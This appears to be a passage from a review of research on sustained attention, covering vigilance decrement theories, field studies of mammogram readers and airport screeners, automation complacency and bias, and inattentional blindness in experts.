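Helton and Russell tried to separate the theories by varying what observers did during a break. Students watched small ovals flash every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when one appeared 25 millimeters from the center of the screen instead of the usual 20. Partway through, some rested for just under two minutes with a countdown on the screen, while others worked on a different task or kept watching for ovals. Depletion theory predicts that complete rest will help most and continuing will help least. A different task should fall between the two, and should help more the less it resembles watching for ovals.

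In the second experiment, with 521 students, the results followed that order. The table compares the period just before the interruption with the one after it. It reports accuracy as A′, a measure of sensitivity on which 1 is perfect.

| Activity during the break | Change in accuracy (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
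| Watching for a particular letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Carrying on with the ovals | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Helton and Russell predicted that the result would be one of two orders out of a possible 120, so they put the probability of being right by chance at 1.7%. This figure overstates the evidence for depletion in particular, because almost any theory would predict that rest would come first and continuing the task last. With those two places fixed, the remaining three tasks would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in three. The results also depend partly on A′, which can shift when only the criterion has changed. There is good evidence that a short rest helps, but weaker evidence for why.

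*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) reports a result that fits neither of the older theories. Halfway through a SART of 1,120 digits, participants either watched a three-minute film of landscapes, did a Stroop task (a demanding test that involves color words), or carried on without a break. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on. If depletion were the cause, the Stroop task should have drained people further, but those who did it held up about as well as those who watched the film. Mind wandering kept rising in all three groups, which the boredom account would not predict after a change of activity. With 13 to 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

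Researchers measure mind wandering with *thought probes*, which interrupt the task to ask people where their attention had just been. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (Zanesco et al., 2024) tracked each person's performance and probe answers over the session in two studies with a total of 730 participants. People whose minds wandered more as the session went on tended to show larger declines in performance.

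A follow-up with 310 students, *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), found the same in an online SART lasting only ten minutes. Changes in a student's accuracy and mind wandering correlated at −0.48, so the two share a little under a quarter of their variation. Students who said they were motivated or interested showed smaller rises in mind wandering and in the variability of their response times. However, their accuracy declined as much as everyone else's, which counts against the idea that better motivation would prevent the decline.

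These studies are evidence against the version of the depletion theory in which mind wandering should decrease. They don't show that mind wandering causes the misses, since people who are already doing badly may give up and let their minds wander. Helton and Russell add that the probes themselves may trigger unrelated thoughts.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people respond to targets while steering in a driving simulator. They reasoned that overload should impair performance when targets come quickly, and boredom when they come slowly. If people were shifting effort to whichever task seemed more worthwhile, performance on one task should improve as the other declined. The declines differed between measures and speeds, and Rann and Almor concluded that elements of all three accounts contributed, which may well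 be right but doesn't distinguish between the theories.

Computational models turn theories into numerical predictions, such as a hit rate or a response time for each part of the session. In *Modeling short-term fatigue decrements in the successive/simultaneous discrimination task*, Curley and Morris built on a model in which the decline comes from *microlapses*, very brief interruptions of effortful processing, and applied it to two vigilance tasks with different memory demands. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* divides observers' responses into attentive judgments and inattentive guesses, and attributes falling detection to a more conservative criterion, lapses and a change in how people guessed.

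*Computational underpinnings of cognitive effortful performance in short timescales* challenges the depletion explanation most directly. In four experiments with about 200 people, correct responses per second fell within blocks of 200 trials and even within blocks of 50. In the accompanying model, this happens because people allocate fewer resources to the task, not because they have fewer. But the model's estimates of allocation are based on performance, so it may be harder than the paper suggests to tell whether people are withholding resources or running low on them.

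### A million mammograms

In 2013, Peter Hancock raised a more basic doubt by calling the vigilance decrement *iatrogenic*, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He argued that experimenters create the decline by imposing a watch that nobody would choose to keep. Evidence from real work was scarce. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database but knew of only four from real work, besides their own trial. In one of these, 16 radar operators watched live air traffic with simulated aircraft mixed in, and their performance did not decline.

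The largest test took place in the English breast screening program. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. Both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so if vigilance declines toward the end, both will be least vigilant for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that reversing the order for one reader would spread the fresh readings more evenly, so that one reader could catch what the other had missed.

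The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centers, with 360 qualified readers and 1,194,147 women. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned its two readers to view it in the same order or in opposite orders. Some of the same-order batches ran backward for both readers, so a reader who got a reversed batch could not tell which group it belonged to. The typical batch contained 35 women.

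Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The program found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, a gain of 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so a gain of that size is unlikely. The readers disagreed about 3.43% of women with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order. Disagreements should have been more common with opposite orders if a fresh reader were catching a tired one's misses.

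The intervention could have failed even if vigilance fell, so the records of individual readers matter. In those records, readers had almost identical odds of detecting a cancer in the first and the fortieth woman of a batch. They did become less willing to call women back for more tests, recalling on average 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the fortieth.

The trial had weaknesses. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned. At 30 of the centers, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, though the results were the same at the 16 centers where this was not possible. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to develop fully. The trial also counted only cancers found by the screening, not those found later.

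The 2024 analysis dealt with the last two problems. Readers often go through several batches in succession, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted all the cases a reader examined without a pause of 20 minutes or more as one session, up to 200 women. For most readers this meant over two hours of work. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening. Again they found no significant fall in detection. The recall rate dropped from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% at the two-hundredth woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The same pattern appeared when readers went through a batch backward, so it was not caused by easier cases coming later.

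In terms of signal detection, sensitivity (d′) held steady and the criterion became more conservative, which is also the change with the broadest support in the laboratory. Laboratory observers make fewer hits when this happens, but here very few hits seemed to be lost. This is probably because English readers start with a very liberal criterion and recall women on minimal signs, so the women they stop recalling when they become stricter are mostly healthy.

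Detection may still have declined slightly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that every five additional women lowered the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.2%, with a confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 100 women, this is a loss of about 4%, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 11% to a small gain. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a statistically significant loss of 5% over the first 100. The two estimates are close, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present the Norwegian result as partly in conflict with theirs. In Norway, false alarms also fell, by about 50 for each cancer that readers no longer caught. However, the Norwegian study did not randomize the order of cases, and its readers may have put difficult ones aside for later.

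Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that screening programs let readers work through up to 200 women's mammograms without a break, partly because readers call back more healthy women for further tests after a break. The evidence that this policy reduces false alarms is strong, but the recommendation understates the uncertainty about whether it also leads readers to miss a few cancers.

None of this applies to exhaustion at the end of a long day. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found that major discrepancies were more common late in shifts and during longer and busier shifts.

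### Airport screeners under load

European rules limit continuous screening of baggage X-rays to 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who said the limit probably came from vigilance research, not from studies of X-ray screening. In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested novices in an hour of simulated screening with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and found no difference between the three.

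Field studies suggest that the pace of work matters more than its duration. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez analyzed how often screeners at an airport caught artificial threats that the system inserted into their images. When screeners handled few images per minute, their hit rate was stable for half an hour. At more than 5.4 images per minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Misses roughly doubled, mostly after the legal limit of 20 minutes.

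Buser and colleagues then persuaded national authorities to let screeners exceed the limit for four months, on condition that the study would stop if security suffered. They randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or to keep to the usual 20. The long sessions averaged 35 minutes. The 22 screeners assigned to long sessions caught 85.5% of the inserted threats, and the 19 assigned to the usual sessions caught 85.7%. Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the load was high, as it was for about 15% of images. At every load, though, screeners worked faster and rejected fewer bags as the session went on.

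Boredom does not easily explain this, because it should do the most damage when there are few bags to look at. Depletion can explain why detection fell under a heavy load, but not why depleted screeners would speed up. Buser and colleagues prefer a theory that Rubinstein proposed in 2020, in which people protect their resources by working faster and clearing more items. This theory is closer to Kurzban's account, since screeners hold back effort before their resources run out.

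Two features of the study weaken this reading. The researchers measured load as images handled per minute, which depends on how fast the screener chooses to work as well as on the queue, so some of the misses at high load may come from rushing. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, so the later minutes of long sessions probably overrepresent people who still felt fresh. Afterward, screeners said on average that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the ideal session lasted about 32. Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, load, time of day and date combined, so an airport might gain more from selection and training than from adjusting shifts.

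### Why the laboratory looks worse

An observer who daydreamed through one of Mackworth's brief signals could not go back to it, but a lapse while reading a mammogram may only delay the reader by a few seconds, because the image stays visible. The reader can also slow down for a difficult image or take a break, and laboratory studies have found that control over the pace improves performance.

Working readers and screeners also have more practice and more at stake than laboratory subjects. English breast screening readers must examine at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test. The screeners in Buser's study learned immediately whether they had caught an inserted threat, and this kind of feedback had kept detection steady on Mackworth's clock. Unlike a missed double step on the clock, a missed cancer can kill someone.

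These conditions occur together in real jobs, so the field studies can't show how much each contributes. The airport results do suggest that pacing matters, because detection fell when bags came quickly and screeners had the least freedom to slow down. Other monitoring jobs offer little of this freedom. Drivers, for example, can't pause the scene to examine a hazard, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time.

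## People supervising automation that rarely fails, from 1983

By the early 1980s, computers had taken over much of the monitoring in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. The operator's job was increasingly to notice when the computer got something wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this job is harder than the one the computer had replaced.

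### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, a former expert may perform like a beginner, and a fault serious enough to need a takeover probably calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but a supervisor who has to act within seconds doesn't have time for that.

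Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as proof that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. This overstates the evidence, because detection on Mackworth's clock fell but did not collapse, and English mammogram readers later worked for two hours with no clear decline in performance. Her argument doesn't depend on the half-hour limit, though. If a designer adds an alarm because people can't keep watch, someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators don't look closely at a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

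Bainbridge argued that even an alert operator has "an impossible task." Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules, only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

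Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She also reported a concern that the problem was still partly hidden, because many supervisors had once run the same processes by hand, which later generations would not have done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents.

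### Catching the machine's failures

An early experiment found little sign that people stop watching when a machine helps them. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Half had an aid that warned them when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. The researchers told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs. It missed two, one early in the session and one near the end.

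Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. At the aid's first failure, students with it took an average of 28 seconds to respond, compared with 14 seconds for the others. By the end of the session there was little difference.

Several features of the task made faults easier to detect. A pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student who was slow to check could still catch it. Everyone also had to look for a second type of fault that the aid did not cover, which kept them scanning the aircraft, and they had no other work to do.

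In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation kept a target centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes a test of this design on 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, each lasting ten seconds, and participants had to catch the ones the computer missed.

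For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half the group and 9 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to cause *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant.

Participants caught 82% of the computer's failures on average when its reliability varied, and 33% when it stayed constant. This difference was statistically significant from the second ten-minute block onward, although both groups had been about equally good at watching the gauges by hand. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automatic monitoring off. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

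A second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This fits the earlier radar result and suggests that people miss a machine's failures mainly when other work competes for their attention.

The level of reliability made no detectable difference within the constant group. Participants who faced seven failures every ten minutes caught about the same small share as those who faced two. But with 24 people divided into four subgroups, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. To explain why consistency mattered, Parasuraman and colleagues used the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device early on and keep it as long as the device behaves the same way.

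A monitor that misses one fault in eight fails fairly often. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by having the automatic monitor fail just once in a half-hour session. Many people who were also busy with the other flight tasks missed this failure, and fewer caught it late in the session than early. People supervising a machine therefore show the same decline over time that Mackworth had found in people watching for signals. However, because each participant contributed only one hit or miss, we cannot tell from the results whether people had become less sensitive, had become more conservative, or had simply not looked.

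Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on work also has some support. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people caught few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some groups then ran the automated task themselves for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation came back on. Bainbridge had proposed manual work to preserve skill, but ten minutes is probably too short to rebuild much skill. More likely, the manual work got people looking at the gauges again.

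### Following a machine's silence or its advice

Other psychologists studied *automation bias*, in which people rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of examining the situation themselves. It leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

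Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick, responded when gauges entered a red zone and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

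Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six. The table shows how many events the average student in each group got right.

| What the aid did | Events | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct instructions | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave wrong instructions | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
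| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the results as a warning about cockpit design.

Yet the aid improved overall accuracy by five events in 100. Students made about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. They were better off with the aid if all errors are equally serious, but worse off if an error on the events it got wrong is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an error on the others. In aviation and security, errors during rare failures could easily be that much more serious.

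Overconfidence in the aid doesn't fully explain these errors, because students relied on it even though they underestimated it. The aid announced 94% of events, but students' average estimate was 81%. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a detectable difference to either type of error. Students trained in the usual way, who were told they could check the aid's instructions, followed 3.8 of the six wrong ones on average. Telling them they must check reduced this to 3.3, not a significant change. Explaining both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced it to 2.6, about a third lower than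 with the usual training, but did not reduce omission errors.

This difference makes sense because after a wrong instruction, the person at least knows which gauge to check. When the machine misses an event, the person has no such cue and has to keep checking all the gauges. A reminder at the start of a session may not be enough to sustain that.

### One explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connected the two lines of research by arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to the others. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes the habit seem safe. Someone with a decision aid saves attention in much the same way, by acting when it gives a warning and not looking for problems when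 it doesn't.

A person can also look at the right information without giving it enough attention. In experiments by Manzey's group, some people followed wrong advice even after they had called up the readings that contradicted it. Their mistakes resemble the recognition errors of radiologists who look at a nodule without registering it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that both problems affect experts as well as novices. In 2005, for example, Metzger and Parasuraman found that experienced air traffic controllers were more likely to miss a conflict between aircraft when an automated aid failed to flag it than when they worked without the aid. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, which is understandable because most practice with a reliable machine consists of seeing it get things right. Parasuraman and Manzey also wrote that training and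 instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is too strong if it means they have no effect, because Skitka's explanation cut commission errors by a third. But instruction alone did not come close to eliminating either type of error.

### When less checking is reasonable

Calling an operator complacent suggests negligence. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures alone do not justify that charge. Attention is limited, and checking a reliable machine takes time from other tasks. Even an operator who checks at the best possible rate, given how often the machine fails and how much each failure matters, will miss some failures. Only an operator who checks less often than that should be called complacent.

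The gauges in the 1993 experiment illustrate how much detection depends on how often someone checks. Suppose a participant glances at all four gauges at regular intervals and always recognizes a fault. Each fault lasts ten seconds, so a glance every 12 seconds would catch about 82% of the failures and a glance every 30 seconds about 33%, which match the two groups' detection rates. The better interval depends on how much a missed fault matters compared with a worse score at tracking or fuel management. The researchers told participants to focus on those two tasks but also to catch every failure the computer missed, so someone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions.

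Even so, the constant-reliability group's behavior does not look entirely rational. The variable-reliability group caught far more failures without doing significantly worse at the other tasks. If the extra checking really interfered so little with those tasks, the constant-reliability group should have done more of it. But the study was small and may have missed a modest drop in performance.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate the best checking rate directly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this type, then applies the model to existing data. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation fell further short of that strategy than others did, which supports the claim that they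 were complacent. But their checking became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. These participants may still have been learning how to divide their attention.

Commission errors are harder to defend as rational. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that the gauges were always right, and each wrong instruction showed them where to look, so one glance would have exposed the error. But that glance would have taken attention from the joystick, and the aid's instructions were right 94% of the time.

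To distinguish complacency from sensibly infrequent checking, a study has to measure how often people check, for example by recording their eye movements, and compare this with an optimal rate. That rate depends on how often the machine fails, how long each failure stays visible, and how much is lost by missing a failure or by making a check. Researchers therefore have to set these losses and explain them to participants in advance. People who check at the optimal rate and still miss failures need a better display or fewer competing tasks, while those who check less often may benefit from feedback or from regularly doing the task by hand.

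## Unexpected objects missed in plain view, from the 1990s

A supervisor can check a display as often as the job requires and still miss a threat on it, because people often fail to notice things they aren't looking for. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to report a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't require a long watch. In most experiments, people miss the object within a few minutes of starting the task.

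### Overlaid films, crosses and a gorilla

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser superimposed films of ball players, so that the players looked partly transparent and seemed to share the same space. Viewers followed one group and ignored the other. Many did not notice a woman with an umbrella walk through the scene, as Simons recounts in *Failures of Awareness*. Simons and Chabris noted in *Gorillas in our midst* (1999) that later researchers mostly neglected these results.

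Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who coined the term "inattentional blindness," used simpler displays. People judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After several trials, another object appeared with the cross, and the experimenters asked whether people had noticed anything else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25 to 75% typically had not. Each participant contributes only one hit or miss, because afterward they know that something extra may appear.

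Simons and Chabris showed 192 people a video of a ball game between two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. After about 50 seconds, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* reports that 46% of viewers missed the event, including 35% of those shown the woman and 56% of those shown the gorilla.

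Some versions of the video had transparent players like Neisser's, which might have made the intruder hard to see. In others, a single camera filmed everyone together, so they were all fully visible. In one version, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest. Half the viewers missed it, though it was on screen for nine seconds.

### Attentional set and task load

What people notice depends partly on their *attentional set*, the features or categories they are prepared to notice. The gorilla was dark, and viewers counting the white team's passes were less likely to see it. In 2001, Steven Most and colleagues confirmed the pattern with shapes on a computer screen. People who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark gray shape more often than a light gray one, and the reverse was true of people who tracked white shapes. About 30% of people missed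 a red cross, even though it was unlike everything else on the screen.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a display while an extra shape crossed it for five seconds. When the shape matched the squares they were tracking, 29% of people missed it, compared with 87% when it matched the squares they were ignoring.

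Danger does not seem to stop people from missing unexpected objects. *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017) describes a computer game in which players dodged missiles, and missiles of one color did more damage. After eight minutes, players were good at avoiding the more damaging missiles, but they were no more likely to notice an unexpected object of that color. In a driving simulator, drivers followed colored signals showing where to turn. When an unexpected motorcycle was the color of the signals they were following, 7% hit it, compared with 36% when it was a color they were ignoring.

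In medicine, the diagnosis a doctor has in mind may work in a similar way. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 patients. Such instructions may also make a radiologist more willing to call a faint spot a lesion, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

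A harder main task also leaves less attention for anything else. In another study in the same review, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the scene and a suture in the middle. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who just watched. About 90% of each group noticed the suture. Counting therefore made a difference only for the swab, the object at the edge. In *Gorillas in our midst*, however, an object's distance from what people were watching had no apparent effect on whether they noticed it. The swab and suture differed in more than position, so we can't tell from the surgical study whether distance matters.

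Displays that help with the main task can also make people miss unexpected objects. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver, some of them with an overlay that outlined nearby nerves and arteries. The overlay made their steering more accurate, but only one of the 15 people who used it noticed either a stray screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who used an ordinary display. In an early flight simulation, four airline pilots landed using a display projected into their line of sight, and two of them never saw a jet parked on the runway. Four pilots are too few to estimate a rate, but the case shows that professionals can miss a large object that is critical to the task.

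### Radiologists looking for lung nodules

Participants in most early experiments were doing an unfamiliar task. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Vo and Wolfe had 24 radiologists search chest CT scans for lung nodules, a task they knew well. Each of the five scans was a stack of images to scroll through and contained about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

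Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla. Observers in a control condition detected it 88% of the time, so it was visible to people who weren't searching for nodules. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. These misses therefore look like recognition errors, not search errors. Brigham and Women's Hospital quotes Wolfe's explanation that the radiologists "were looking for cancer nodules, not gorillas."

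Because a gorilla in a lung has no medical meaning, the same group of researchers later tested whether radiologists would miss real abnormalities. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in seven chest scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes, and no one had told the radiologists about either. The mass went unreported by 66% of them and the lymph nodes by 30%. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would notice these abnormalities.

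The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule. Some radiologists may have missed it because they followed the instructions and didn't look at that part of the image. Most of those who missed the gorilla, by contrast, had looked at it.

### A parcel, a pirate and a gun

For *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Erika Näsholm, Sarah Rohlfing and James Sauer tested 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored CCTV footage and 87 civilians who never had. Participants imagined they were responsible for the security of an alley and described anything threatening aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. The main event was a 50-second scene in which people pushed each other, made an apparent drug deal and stole a bicycle. During this scene, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel and left, and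 in another she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot. When the researchers asked 20 other people to look for her, all of them found her.

In a questionnaire afterward, 66% of participants failed to report the woman accurately. The parcel was relevant to security and the pirate was not. Fewer participants missed the woman with the parcel (55%) than the pirate (79%). The operators did no better than the civilians, and those with more than ten years of experience did no better than other operators.

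Some of these misses were failures to identify the woman; one participant reported a man with a saxophone. When the researchers accepted any mention of a person in the background, the miss rate fell to 24% for the parcel and 54% for the pirate. A vague report might be enough to make someone in a control room look again, so the lower figures may be more relevant there.

How long participants had been watching made no detectable difference. Half saw the scene after about a minute of footage, and the others after 42 minutes of an alley with an occasional pedestrian. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that participants whose attention had drifted may have refocused when the main event began. If so, a fresh observer would be just as likely to miss the woman, and rest breaks would not help much.

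Simons and Schlosser tested whether people would miss something that put them in danger. At a police academy in Illinois, 100 trainees and 75 experienced officers took part in a simulated traffic stop. They approached a parked car to give an actor playing the driver a ticket or a warning for running a stop sign. A gun lay on the passenger side of the dashboard, in full view through the driver's window. Everyone who noticed it reacted, so the researchers did not have to rely on later answers.

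In total, 58% of the trainees and 33% of the officers missed the gun. Half the drivers were polite and half were hostile. Slightly fewer participants noticed the gun when the driver was hostile, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The stop may not have been stressful enough for the driver's manner to matter, since everyone knew it was an exercise. The dashboard is also an unusual place to leave a gun, and being watched by the academy's director may have made participants concentrate on procedure.

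### Expertise and learning what to ignore

Experience might help because it makes the main task easier, leaving more attention for other things. The police results fit this explanation, because trainees were still learning what to say and where to stand. But among the experienced officers, who averaged 12 years of patrol work, length of service was almost unrelated to whether they noticed the gun.

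Experience might also hurt, because experts learn what to ignore. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, tested this with 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices, who judged whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. In the last pair, one print contained a gorilla. For half the participants, it was a small figure near the edge. For the others, it covered most of the print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure, which analysts learn to disregard because pressure varies from print to print.

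Only two of the 20 analysts shown the large gorilla noticed it, compared with nine of the 20 novices. Yet the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair, 108 seconds against 55, and were right about 93% of the prints overall, compared with 69% for novices. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they noticed the small gorilla. Robson and Tangen concluded that the analysts missed the large gorilla because their expertise had taught them to ignore that kind of variation.

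This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The difference disappears if only people who mentioned the gorilla during the comparison itself count as noticing it. The analysts were also about 20 years older than the novices, and inattentional blindness may increase with age. Robson and Tangen reply that age should then have affected detection of the small gorilla too. But with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of age on noticing the small gorilla.

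In another study, certified anesthesiologists and medical students watched a video of a simulated operation and reported abnormalities. The anesthesiologists were less likely than the students to notice that the patient's head moved or that a catheter was leaking, possibly because they were concentrating on the heart and lungs. Unlike missing a gorilla in a fingerprint, missing a leaking catheter can harm the patient.

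The table compares trained observers with less experienced ones.

| Trained observers | Unexpected object | Trained observers who missed it | Comparison group who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Gorilla in a lung scan | 83% | 100% (no medical training) |
| CCTV operators | Woman leaving a parcel | 61% | 50% (civilians) |
| CCTV operators | Pirate | 76% | 81% (civilians) |
| Police officers | Gun on the dashboard | 33% | 58% (trainees) |
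| Fingerprint analysts | Small gorilla | 70% | 80% (novices) |
| Fingerprint analysts | Large gorilla | 90% | 55% (novices) |
| Anesthesiologists | Patient's head movement | 58% | 17% (students) |
| Anesthesiologists | Leaking catheter | 77% | 61% (students) |

*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 samples totaling 1,153 people, including all the samples in the table except the fingerprint analysts. The unexpected object was missed by 62% of novices and 56% of experts. The experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times the novices' (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28), so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit from expertise, no benefit or a modest disadvantage.

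Results also varied widely between studies. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that in a new study, the experts' odds of noticing could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly seven times the novices' odds. They expected experts to do better when the object was relevant to their field, but the data leaned the other way, though the analysis included too few samples to take that seriously. The typical sample had 73 people, while detecting an effect as small as the average would take more than 1,000.

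Ekelund and colleagues doubt the assumption that experts have attention to spare. An expert may do a task much better than a novice and still find it demanding. The radiologists who missed the gorilla, for example, found only 55% of the nodules they were looking for. On this view, experience should help most when the main task has become nearly automatic.

### Missed or unreported

Most of these studies depend on people's answers to questions like "Did you notice anything unusual?" Someone who answers no may have seen nothing. They may also have glimpsed something but not trusted it, or worried that a yes would look like neglect of the main task. In those last two cases, the miss comes from a conservative criterion, meaning a reluctance to say yes.

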